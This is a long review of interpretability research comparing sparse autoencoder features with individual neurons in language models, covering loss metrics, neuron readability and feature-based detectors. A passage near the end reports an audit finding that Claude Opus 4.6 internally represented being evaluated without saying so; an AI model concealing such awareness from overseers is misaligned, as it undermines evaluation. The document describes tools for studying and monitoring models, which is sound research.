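Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an autoencoder of unlimited size would return an ideal set of "true features", and that smaller ones return coarser summaries of the same set. On that view, splitting one base64 feature into three shows the same set in more detail. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, argue that increasing the size does not lead to a single correct list of features, which would have to be complete and contain only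 indivisible items.

Completeness can be tested by moving features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. If adding a feature improves the reconstruction, it carries information that the smaller autoencoder lacks. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller one already has that information, and the feature can only replace existing ones. In a comparison of GPT-2 autoencoders with 768 and 1,536 features, 657 features in the larger one had no close counterpart in the smaller, including one that responds to the phrase "make sure". Small autoencoders therefore omit some things entirely and represent others less precisely.

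To test whether features are indivisible, the researchers trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. It had 2,304 features and used about four of them to reconstruct each of the 49,152 directions. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E, among others. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the original feature out of five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions.

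A sparsity penalty can lead an autoencoder to learn such compound features even when the model has none. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes, and the same reasoning applies to languages. Suppose a model represents three languages and three subjects as six directions at right angles to one another. An autoencoder with six features needs two of them to represent a French legal text, with a total strength of 2 if each has a strength of 1. An autoencoder with nine features can have one for each pair of language and subject, and can represent the same text with a single French law feature at a strength of 1.41. The penalty is lower with the nine compound features, so the larger autoencoder might have no general French feature, even though the model represents French separately from subject.

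However, compounds are not always artefacts. The model itself may represent a combination separately, as Bricken and colleagues suggest for "the" in physics text. The autoencoder's list of features is not enough on its own to tell which case applies.

The base64 finding is partly about the model itself. Strings of base64 put the model's activity into a recognisable region, autoencoders of several sizes, trained on two transformers, place at least one feature there, and activity along those directions makes further base64 output more likely. The same holds for Arabic script. The number of features in the region and their exact borders depend on the autoencoder. "This model has three base64 features" therefore describes one autoencoder, as does the count of 540 language-specific features in Llama 3.2 1B.

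Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing one that suits the task, which seems sensible for languages. A small dictionary may be enough to detect French, but it takes a larger one to find that a model distinguishes base64 that encodes text from other base64.

### How much do the features leave out?

An autoencoder's output is never exactly the activity that went in, and the difference may contain features it has missed. One way to measure the loss is to put the reconstruction in place of the real activity and see how much worse the model predicts. The usual summary is the loss recovered:

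$$R = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L}{L_0 - L}$$

Here $L$ is the model's normal loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is its loss with the reconstruction in place, and $L_0$ is its loss with the activity set to zero. In Bricken and colleagues' main run, *R* was 79%, so the reconstruction kept 79% of the MLP layer's contribution to prediction. In their largest run, with 131,072 features, *R* was 94.5%. They advise taking both numbers "with a significant grain of salt", partly because they expect a long tail of features, where each further percentage point would require more features than the last.

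The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq has argued that such percentages overstate how well the autoencoder works. Setting a whole residual stream to zero ruins the model's predictions, so $L_0$ is huge and almost anything scores well by comparison. If the normal loss is 2, the loss with zeros is 12 and the loss with the autoencoder is 2.5, then *R* is 95%, but the rise of 0.5 means that the probability of the correct token has fallen by about 40% on a typical token. Lowering the loss also takes more training as models get better, so a difference of 0.5 represents far more training at low losses than at high ones.

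Bushnaq preferred to measure the damage by the computing power needed to train a model that predicts as well as the damaged one. By his estimate, inserting one of the best autoencoders then available typically reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The best result he knew of was a tenth, for the GPT-4 autoencoder with 16 million features. The estimate is rough because it relies on curves relating loss to computing power, which take a lot of resources to establish for each model. But it gives a much better sense of the scale of the damage than a percentage in the high nineties.

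His objection applies less to the 79% figure. Zeroing the only MLP layer of a one-layer model leaves its embedding and attention in place, so the baseline is a weaker model and not a wrecked one. For residual streams, changing the baseline makes a visible difference. Leask and colleagues report the loss recovered for GPT-2 both ways, once with zeros and once with the average activity in place of the real one:

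| Features | Recovered, against zeros | Recovered, against the average |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 91.5% | 87.6% |
| 12,288 | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| 98,304 | 98.0% | 97.0% |

In the largest autoencoder, the unrecovered part is one and a half times as large with the milder baseline. Increasing the number of features eightfold, from 12,288 to 98,304, recovers only about one more point on either measure.

The other common measure, variance explained, has a similar weakness. The single dominant direction that Delisle and Tan identified is easy to reconstruct and accounts for most of the variance, so it hides errors everywhere else. If it holds a share *w* of the variance and the autoencoder gets it almost exactly right, then

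$$\text{unexplained share elsewhere} \approx \frac{\text{reported unexplained share}}{1 - w}$$

In GPT-2, one direction holds about 97% of the total variance (*w* ≈ 0.97). The reported unexplained share is about 0.4% of the total, which is roughly 13% of the variance outside that direction. In Qwen 2.5 7B, an autoencoder that explained 99.96% of the total variance left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Across the models tested, this share ranged from 12% to 33%.

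Those autoencoders were fairly small, with four features per coordinate of the stream, so larger ones should do better. The distortion was also much milder in Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of autoencoders, where the error outside the dominant direction was about twice the reported error. Delisle and Tan reduced the problem by removing that direction before training and adding it back afterwards, which cut the damage to predictions by up to 44% in the most affected models.

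Reconstruction error is little reason to doubt a feature that has passed an ablation test, because the usual test subtracts only that feature from the model's real activity and leaves in place the part the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The error matters more for claims that the model lacks a feature. If an autoencoder leaves a fifth of the activity unexplained, not finding a Vietnamese or an English feature in it is weak evidence that the model has none.

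### Reading a feature's role from the weights

The scores that random models can match are all computed from texts that activate a feature. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) use the model's weights instead and need no text. Multiplying a feature's decoder direction by the unembedding matrix gives the tokens it promotes, much like the logit weights of the 2023 study. Multiplying its encoder weights by the embedding matrix gives the tokens that tend to activate it.

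A feature counted as semantic if the top ten tokens in its list were spelled alike and had similar embeddings, and if its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. About 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B qualified based on the tokens they promote, with more in the first and last layers than in the middle. One feature in a late layer of the 9B model promotes "your" and its equivalents in Thai, Korean and Lithuanian.

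In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no early features qualified when judged by the tokens they promote, but more than half did in the last layer. When judged by the tokens that activate them, fewer features qualified in later layers. Early features seem to recognise input and late ones to predict output, which fits the account that a model's first and last layers are language-specific.

The researchers then removed 100 semantic features in each of several layers and measured the change in the score of the token most associated with each feature. As a control, they removed another feature of matching size that was active at the same position. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88 to 100% of pairs, with a median change of 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. Some of this effect is built into the test, because subtracting a direction that contributes directly to a token's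 score will lower that score unless later layers compensate, but the test confirms that they usually don't.

Liu and Deng set the cut-off for each criterion at the median of one chosen layer, and the figure of about a quarter depends on that choice. In that layer, an eighth of the features would pass if the three criteria were unrelated, and half would pass if they always agreed. The pattern across layers is more reliable because it barely changed when they moved the cut-offs.

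The other three quarters are not meaningless either. A base64 feature promotes strings such as "zf", "mF" and "Gp", which have no common spelling, and a French feature has to promote thousands of unrelated words. Both could easily fail the criteria and still have a clear role. A feature can also act through attention, by changing which earlier tokens a token attends to or how strongly later tokens attend to it. Liu and Deng find that features are most involved in attention in the middle layers, where the fewest Gemma features have a coherent list of tokens.

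## Are single neurons readable after all?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely because single neurons seemed unreadable. In a blind rating of neurons and features from the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median feature scored 12. In 2026, several researchers examined neurons in much larger models and concluded that most of these neurons make sense. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because "readable" means different things in different studies.

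### The 2023 ratings

Adam Jermyn, who co-wrote the 2023 study, rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. For each one, Jermyn looked at the text that activated it and the tokens it promoted, and tried to form a hypothesis about what it represented. Jermyn then gave the hypothesis up to 3 points for confidence, 5 for its fit with the activating tokens, 3 for its fit with the promoted tokens and 3 for specificity.

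The researchers divided each unit's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and drew text from all of them, to avoid judging units only by their strongest activations. Jermyn scored 412 intervals. A score of 0 for a neuron means Jermyn could form no hypothesis about it. Features scored higher than neurons throughout the range, but their activations also fitted the hypotheses less well when weak.

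The ratings came from one person who had worked on the method, which is limited support for a general conclusion, so the researchers added two automated tests. In the first, the language model Claude wrote an explanation of each unit and used it to predict the unit's activations on new text. Its predictions were clearly better for features than for neurons. In the second, Claude used the explanation to judge whether the unit promoted a given token. It averaged 74% for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. Neurons were therefore harder to explain than features, but not as opaque as a median of 0 suggests.

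### Three claims about neurons

The debate about readable neurons often merges three claims: that a neuron has one job, that a concept has its own neuron, and that a few neurons are enough to identify a concept. Four imaginary ways for a model to represent Arabic show how these can come apart:

| Arrangement | Does each neuron involved have one job? | Does Arabic have its own neuron? | Can a few neurons identify Arabic? |
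|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron fires on all Arabic text and nothing else | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hundreds of neurons each fire on one Arabic word | Yes | No | No |
| Arabic shares each of its two neurons with other languages | No | No | Yes |
| Arabic slightly changes the output of hundreds of neurons with mixed jobs | No | No | No |

The third row is the toy example with four neurons and six languages. If only one language is present at a time, neurons 1 and 2 are on together only for Arabic, although neither is specific to Arabic.

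Jermyn's rating tested whether a neuron has a single function, while the search for a neuron that behaved like the Arabic script feature tested whether Arabic has its own neuron. Most neurons could have a single function even if none of them is specific to Arabic.

### Does a neuron have one job?

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that most neurons in modern language models do have one job. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the model's neuron poles mainly do one thing, sometimes with minor extensions of it. Roughly 7% do two connected things, and Cammarata cannot yet explain the remaining 2 to 4%. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons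 interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In the gated MLP layers of most recent models, a neuron's activation can be negative, in which case the neuron subtracts its direction from the residual stream instead of adding it. A neuron with positive activations on French and negative activations on recipes would have two poles, each responding to one kind of text. The ReLU neurons of 2023 had no negative activations, so each had only one pole.

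Counting poles separately is reasonable, because later layers can respond differently to adding a direction and subtracting it. However, the figure for whole neurons would be lower. If 90% of poles had one job and a neuron's two poles were independent, each pole would have one job in 81% of neurons, and most of those neurons would still have two jobs, one per pole.

The figure also depends on how much weak activity the count includes. One neuron in the essay fires strongly on the *Titanic* and may fire weakly on text about other voyages, or about steam engines and other technology of the period. Cammarata counts these as extensions of a single function. When only strong activations count, about 97% of the neurons in the small samples that Cammarata examined more closely were not arbitrary mixtures. The 2023 rating covered weak and strong intervals equally, which probably explains some of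 the difference in results. Nobody has yet applied the 2023 rubric to the neurons of a large model, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the scoring.

Cammarata also suggests that neurons that seem to have several functions arise through "recursive generalization", in which a neuron first detects one thing during training and then extends to related things. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Under superposition, by contrast, a model puts unrelated features on the same neuron only because they seldom interfere, so the grouping is close to arbitrary.

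This explanation can account for groupings that look odd in the finished model. The risk is that someone who already knows what a neuron responds to can often find a chain of associations between the items. To test for this, raters could judge a mix of real neurons and artificial ones, made by combining the activating texts of two unrelated neurons, without knowing which were real. If raters found a single function in most of the artificial neurons too, the 90% figure would be weak evidence about the model.

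The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, replaces some of this judgement with measurements. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) traced which earlier neurons caused each activation of a neuron in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and which later neurons used the result. They then clustered these small circuits into "modes", which group activations by what the neuron was doing in the model rather than by how similar the texts looked. Most neurons had only one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, a neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

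They also had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write a description of each, which they tested in three ways:

1. A language model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage. Its accuracy was 95% when the alternative was random text.
2. The researchers switched a neuron off, then replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired.
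3. A model wrote new text to activate the neuron, and the neuron fired more strongly than on anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

These tests are better than asking whether an explanation sounds plausible, but random text is an easy comparison. For a neuron that responds to French text about cooking, the description "French text" is far too broad, yet it would still separate the passages that activate the neuron from most random ones. An accurate description also scores well whether it lists one job or several, so the tests support the claim that people can describe neurons. The evidence that most neurons have one main job comes from the modes.

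A neuron can activate on several unrelated kinds of text and still add only one concept to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue for judging neurons by what they add. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they found a neuron that promotes "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention the name. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

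That figure counts cases rather than neurons, so it is not a stricter version of Cammarata's 90%. What it shows about readability also depends on what the reader wants to know. This neuron reveals a lot about why the model wrote "John" but very little about whether a passage is about computer security or the Bible, because it fires on both.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still start from the older view that neurons are polysemantic, with each one contributing to several features depending on the context. They assume this in their work on a one-layer model rather than showing it. Neuron 1 in the toy example fits this description. It always writes the same direction, which forms half of the signal for Arabic when neuron 2 is also active and half of the signal for Hebrew when neuron 3 is. Whether such a neuron would count towards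 the 1% depends on whether Arabic and Hebrew are "unrelated" concepts. A researcher might well call them related, since both are languages.

### How many neurons does a task need?

If a model used hundreds of thousands of neurons for every prediction, a researcher who understood each one might still be unable to follow the computation. Several of the 2026 studies therefore measured how many neurons a model needs, a separate question from whether each neuron has a single function.

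Arora and colleagues measured this for a single grammatical choice. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the start of a sentence, such as "The athlete that the managers like", and compared the scores of the singular verb "does" and the plural "do". Their aim was to find a circuit, a small set of units that accounts for the behaviour. They ranked all the units by their estimated influence on the difference between the two scores, kept the top ones and replaced the activations of the rest with their averages. They then calculated the faithfulness of the circuit:

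$$F = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{none}}}$$

Here *m* is the average score difference between the right and wrong verb. If *m* is 4 in the full model, 3.8 with only the circuit working normally, and 0 with every unit set to its average, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.95.

Arora and colleagues found two reasons why earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse than autoencoder features. First, those comparisons used the output of the MLP layer, whose coordinates are not neurons, because the second matrix has already mixed the neurons together. Measuring the neurons before that matrix made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, the earlier comparisons estimated each unit's influence less accurately, and a more accurate method closed the remaining gap. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect faithfulness, which matched the size of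 the circuit built from autoencoder features. The model has about 459,000 neurons, although the method counts a neuron separately at each position in the sentence.

The Llama autoencoders came from a public collection and reconstruct the model's activity poorly in some layers, which might have put the features at a disadvantage. But neurons were also competitive with features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, where the researchers used a different collection. The result is good evidence that a small set of neurons can control subject-verb agreement, a simple grammatical choice. However, that task is much narrower than writing in a given language, and the experiment did not test whether each of the 200 neurons has only one function.

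In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues traced how the chat version of the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 influential neurons for this question and selected 23 whose automated descriptions were particularly meaningful. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. Changing the strength of a group altered the model's answer for five of the six groups. For most of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital. The 23 neurons are not a fair sample of the 257, however, because the researchers chose them for their meaningful descriptions.

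Tigges and colleagues tested how many neurons Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needs for ordinary text. In each layer of this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. At each layer and token, they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the loss by 2.9%. If the normal loss were 2, it would rise to about 2.06, and the probability of the correct next token would typically fall by about 6%.

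This supports focusing on strong activations when describing a neuron, because the weak ones contribute little to the average prediction. But the 92.2% figure excludes a shared expert that processes every token. inneratom-ai (2026) calculated in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons when the shared expert is included. Ranking all the neurons together would require keeping only 12% to stay within the same rise in loss.

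inneratom-ai then measured 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, the study found how many neurons it had to keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed rose about twentyfold. The number rose in every family of dense models, the ones without separate experts:

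| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These numbers are compatible with Arora and colleagues' circuits of about 200 neurons. Those circuits only had to preserve the preference for one verb form over another, with the neurons outside the circuit fixed at their average values. The larger counts are for all next-token predictions, with the remaining neurons set to zero.

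This evidence doesn't fully support the title of inneratom-ai's post. A rising count makes whole predictions harder to follow, but it doesn't contradict the claim that most neurons have one function. A larger model could use more neurons because each does something more specific, much as a larger autoencoder replaces one feature with several narrower ones. inneratom-ai plans a separate study of Cammarata's 90% figure.

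Neurons in mixture-of-experts models appear selective, with their strongest activations falling on few different tokens, but only when researchers look at the tokens that the router sends to each expert. In two such models, grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. The router can therefore make neurons look selective. For instance, if it sent only French text to one expert, every active neuron there would look like a French neuron. inneratom-ai had not checked this in the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the router's choice depends much less on which token it receives.

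### Does the choice of text matter?

Average loss can hide what happens on unusual text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that the case for readable neurons depends on the documents Goodfire used. Interpretability is most useful when a model receives unfamiliar input, so an explanation that works only on ordinary text may fail when people need it. The post suggests testing neurons on gibberish, tokens that make models behave strangely, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt.

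The same concern applies to rare scripts and encodings. Suppose Arabic script made up 0.13% of a test set, as it did of the one-layer model's training data, and had an average loss. Doubling the loss on Arabic would then raise the overall loss by only about 0.13%, well within a limit of 2.9%. Removing weak activations could therefore make a model much worse at Arabic or base64 while barely affecting it on English prose.

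This matters for features spread over many neurons, because each neuron may contribute only a little. Researchers could measure the effect directly by applying the same cut to text in one language or encoding at a time. If the loss rose by about 3% on Arabic as well as English, a modest number of strong activations would be enough for both. If it rose much more on Arabic, that would mean the model relies on weak activations for Arabic text in a way that doesn't show up in the average.

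### Superposition in the stream but not in the neurons

Readable neurons would not make superposition disappear from the whole model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, at least in well-trained models that are close to their full capacity. Linsefors gives four reasons:

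- Superposition in both places would produce too much interference.
- The stream has a much greater need to compress information.
- Correcting the resulting errors would probably cost more than it gained.
- A method called VPD, which divides a model's weights into subcomponents, finds fewer active MLP subcomponents than there are neurons.

The sizes of the two spaces support the second reason. In Llama 3.1 8B, roughly 459,000 neurons write to a stream with 4,096 coordinates. At most 4,096 directions can be at right angles to one another, so most of the directions that the neurons write must overlap with others. Each layer's neurons form a larger space, with 14,336 dimensions, and each neuron has its own nonlinear function, which makes a neuron a natural place for a separate concept.

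The number of subcomponents found is less conclusive because it depends partly on the method. If the neurons stored more features than there were neurons, a complete method should find more subcomponents than neurons. But a method can miss rare subcomponents or merge related ones, just as a small autoencoder can miss or merge features.

If Linsefors is right, autoencoders would still be useful for the residual stream, where most of the language features in larger models come from, but there would be less reason to train them on neuron outputs, as Bricken and colleagues did. The weights between neurons would also remain hard to read. Turner and colleagues explain that when features interact through a compressed stream, some pairs have large "interference weights" between them that do nothing useful. Neurons in different layers also interact through the stream, so two perfectly readable neurons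 could appear strongly connected even though the connection plays no role in the model's computation.

### Readable neurons and languages

Some neurons in the 2026 work have labels that mention languages. In the Dallas circuit, the group for the word "capital" includes an "English-specific" neuron in layer 3 and a "multilingual" one in layer 4. The group for "state" has an English-specific neuron in layer 0 and a multilingual one in layer 2. In both groups, the English-specific neuron is in the earlier layer, which fits the evidence that early layers depend more on the language of the text and middle layers more on its meaning. But two pairs from one circuit are only an illustration, and these neurons appear to respond to particular words rather than to English text in general. Arora and colleagues also traced how the model finds antonyms in several languages, a task Anthropic had studied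 with transcoder features, and they present the result as further support for neuron circuits.

A neuron that responds to only one thing may not help identify a language. Cammarata notes that the share of poles that respond to only one thing depends partly on whether closely related idioms in two languages count as the same thing. For most purposes, a neuron that fires on an idiom in both English and French responds to one thing, but its activity does not indicate which language the text is in.

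The same distinction applies to facts. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to the fact. Individual neurons can therefore be readable even when no single neuron represents the fact, and the same might be true of a language.

This suggests another explanation for the Arabic script feature, which could involve many neurons even if each responded to only one property. For example, one hypothetical neuron might fire on non-Latin scripts, another on right-to-left text and a third on scripts with joined letters. Arabic would activate all three, Hebrew the first two and Russian only the first. An autoencoder could then find a direction for Arabic that combined the three neurons. A feature spread over several neurons is therefore not enough to prove superposition.

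Neuron 489, the closest match to both the Arabic and the Hebrew feature, might be a neuron of this kind that detects text not in English. Cammarata's work on InceptionV1, an older image-recognition model, makes this plausible. With an improved design, the model remained broadly readable across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, where larger versions had neurons for specific kinds. A language model with only 512 neurons might likewise have one neuron for many foreign languages. This interpretation of neuron 489 is inferred from the image model, and none of these researchers reports testing it.

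At least some of the model's neurons still look like the arbitrary mixtures that superposition predicts. Neuron 489 favours Russian and Korean tokens but hardly promotes Arabic ones, which a neuron for all non-English text should also promote. Another neuron fires on both academic citations and Korean text, which have no obvious category in common.

Researchers could settle the question by training perhaps ten copies of the model with different starting weights and running them all on the same sentences in many languages. If models naturally form a neuron for non-English text, most copies should have one that fires on nearly every language except English. If the mix of languages that share a neuron is arbitrary, it should change from copy to copy.

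The comparison would need a baseline, because some mixtures will match by chance. Suppose every neuron fired on five languages chosen at random from 20. A neuron in one copy would share only 1.25 languages on average with any given neuron in another. But with 512 neurons to choose from, two or three would probably share at least four of its five languages. One good match would therefore prove little. The same groupings would have to recur more often than in randomly shuffled data.

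Checkpoints saved during training would provide a second test. Recursive generalization predicts that neuron 489 first responded to one language or script and then extended to similar ones. If it instead began to fire on Russian and Korean at unrelated times, with no intermediate step between them, an arbitrary mixture would be more likely. Even if the tests clearly showed that neuron 489 is a "non-English" neuron, a researcher would still have to combine it with other neurons to identify Arabic script, as the autoencoder does.

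## What do the features make visible to someone inspecting a model?

Someone who inspects a model may be trying to do any of four things. For Arabic script in the one-layer model, they would be:

1. Noticing that the model represents Arabic script, without having set out to look for it.
2. Detecting Arabic script in new text from the model's activity.
3. Predicting what the model will write if someone changes that activity.
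4. Accounting for every step between an Arabic sentence and the model's next token.

People use "transparency" for all of these, but one is possible without the others. For example, a classifier can detect Arabic almost perfectly even when nobody knows what the model does with that information. Sharkey and colleagues set a demanding standard for understanding how a network makes decisions, which is to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve practical goals such as controlling it.

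### Noticing what nobody was looking for

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish reverse engineering, in which researchers start from a model's components and try to work out what each one does, from concept-based methods, in which they start from a human idea and look for components that match it. Only reverse engineering can reveal an idea the researchers didn't already have.

Someone reverse engineering the model by reading each neuron's top examples would have missed Arabic script, which appeared only once in the lists that Bricken and colleagues collected. A rare script appears in a neuron's list only if it activates that neuron more strongly than nearly all other text. The lists also omit anything that lowers a neuron's output, and the Arabic feature lowers the output of the neurons where its weights are largest. The feature's own top examples have neither problem, and a reader would see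 the pattern in them at once.

The feature for base64 that encodes ASCII text is a better example of discovery than the Arabic feature, because anyone could have guessed that the model distinguishes Arabic and then checked. A researcher looking for the base64 distinction with a classifier would have needed two labelled sets of strings, one encoding text and the other encoding other data, and nobody had a reason to make them. The autoencoder separated the two without labels, but a researcher had to decode the strings to explain the separation. An automated label based on the same examples might well have been just "base64", which would have hidden the difference.

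In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that sparse autoencoders are best at discovering unknown concepts. They separate tasks where the concept is an input, such as "does this text mention dogs?", from tasks where it is an output, such as "what do popular headlines have in common?" An autoencoder trained on headlines produces a list of candidate concepts, including protests, economic inequality and cats, and a researcher can check which of them predict clicks. Even an ordinary concept counts as unknown if the researcher could not have named it beforehand. In their view, the method's worst results come from tasks where the concept is an input.

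The distinction between discovery and detection fits the base64 case well. But discovery is harder to score, and researchers can report many successes without counting the failures.

Anthropic still uses features in this exploratory way. Its researchers typically start with transcripts of worrying behaviour and look for important features active in them, such as features for distress or for awareness of being evaluated. The number of activations is a problem. If 50 features are active on each token, a 500-token reply produces 25,000 activations to interpret, many of them about syntax or word choice.

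As a possible remedy, Anthropic in June 2026 described averaging the residual stream over a whole conversation turn and training the autoencoder on the averages. The same reply would then produce only 50 activations. The researchers tried this on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, using a turn in which the assistant wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9. The strongest ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles. A language model acting as judge preferred the turn-averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. They were worse for picking the turn out of ten, with 74% accuracy against 95% for ordinary features, which often capture specific phrases. Averaging should preserve a feature for a language that runs through a whole turn, but it might lose one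 for a short base64 string in a long reply.

Natural-language descriptions of activations are an alternative to autoencoder features as a discovery tool. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used these descriptions to find cases where the model internally represented that it was being evaluated but did not mention this in its output, and they corroborated the findings with independent methods.

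### Detecting a known property in new text

A researcher who already knows what to look for can use a simpler tool than features, usually a linear probe. A probe takes a weighted sum of the model's raw activity, with weights learned from labelled examples. An autoencoder computes its feature strengths from that same activity, so they can't contain information that the activity lacks. But they could still make the right pattern easier to find when labelled examples are few or faulty.

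In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They trained probes on features of Gemma 2 9B and compared them with five kinds of classifier trained on the model's raw activity. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data, first from the five ordinary classifiers alone and then with the feature-based probes included. With plenty of balanced data, they picked a feature-based probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including the probes slightly lowered average performance on the test data. Including them also did not meaningfully improve average performance when the researchers cut the training examples to as few as two, unbalanced the classes or flipped some of the labels.

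These results cast doubt on Anthropic's earlier comparison, where features recognised harmful biology prompts better than raw activity did. Both classifiers in that comparison took each number's maximum over all the tokens in a prompt. The maximum shows how strongly a feature ever appeared, but it means little for a coordinate of the residual stream, because the coordinates have no special status. Kantamneni and colleagues found that features won 19.6% of the time when feature-based probes could use every token but raw-activity probes saw only the last one. That fell to 8.7% with a stronger baseline, in which the raw-activity probes could also learn which tokens to weigh.

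Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) got a more favourable result with Gemma 2 in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. They summed each feature's strength over the whole text, set the sum to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise, and gave the results to a simple classifier. On toxic text in several languages, this scored 0.85 to 0.90 on F1, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for raw activity. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are toxic with the share of toxic texts that are flagged. However, the raw-activity classifier again used only the last token, so the higher score may be due more to the extra tokens than to the features.

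Peng and colleagues describe a further test, in which Wu and colleagues compared methods for detecting 500 concepts in Gemma 2 2B. Four other methods, including logistic regression and asking a language model, detected the concepts better than autoencoder features did. After such results, the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

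One of Kantamneni and colleagues' cases does favour a feature. A widely used dataset labels sentences as grammatical or not, and a majority vote of three language models disagreed with about 25% of the labels. The researchers trained several classifiers on the faulty labels and tested them on the sentences where the vote and the label disagreed. A classifier based on one feature for ungrammatical text did considerably better on these sentences than logistic regression on raw activity, plausibly because a single feature is much less able to fit the label errors than logistic regression with thousands of weights. But a researcher could also have found the mislabelled sentences with logistic regression, and the classifiers were about equally accurate over all the sentences.

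A feature-based detector has little practical value for identifying languages, because an ordinary text classifier such as fastText works at least as well. But the features provide evidence about the model, such as whether Gemma represents French, which fastText cannot provide.

### Detectors that have to work in other languages

A detector for harmful requests is of limited use if users can avoid it by switching to Arabic. Features might help, since many respond to the same meaning in several languages.

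A feature's label can be plausible and still mislead. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B for mentions of living rooms. On English sentences, it ranked a random sentence containing "living room" above a random one without it 99% of the time. On French translations, it did so only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers also had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages, and the feature was most active on the English phrase and not active at all on the French one. The full probe combined this feature with others, but dropping those that seemed irrelevant improved the French result by only 0.024 on a scale from 0 to 1. The main fault was therefore in the living-room feature, which should have been labeled "the English phrase 'living room'".

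Gallifant and colleagues found a smaller loss when classifying toxic text. Classifiers trained on English features scored 15 to 20% lower on F1 when applied to Spanish, Russian and German than classifiers trained on each of those languages. Translating the texts into English first did not work better than training on the original language.

*Qwen-Scope* describes a simpler detector, tested on 13 languages. For each feature *f*, the Qwen Team calculated

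$$\Delta_f = P(f \text{ fires} \mid \text{toxic text}) - P(f \text{ fires} \mid \text{clean text})$$

and selected up to ten features with the largest differences. The detector flags a text if any selected feature fires on any token. In English, it scored above 0.90 on F1 in both Qwen3 1.7B and Qwen3 8B. Half of the test texts were toxic, so flagging everything would have scored 0.67. The detector needs little data: with a tenth of the examples for choosing features, it kept about 99% of its performance.

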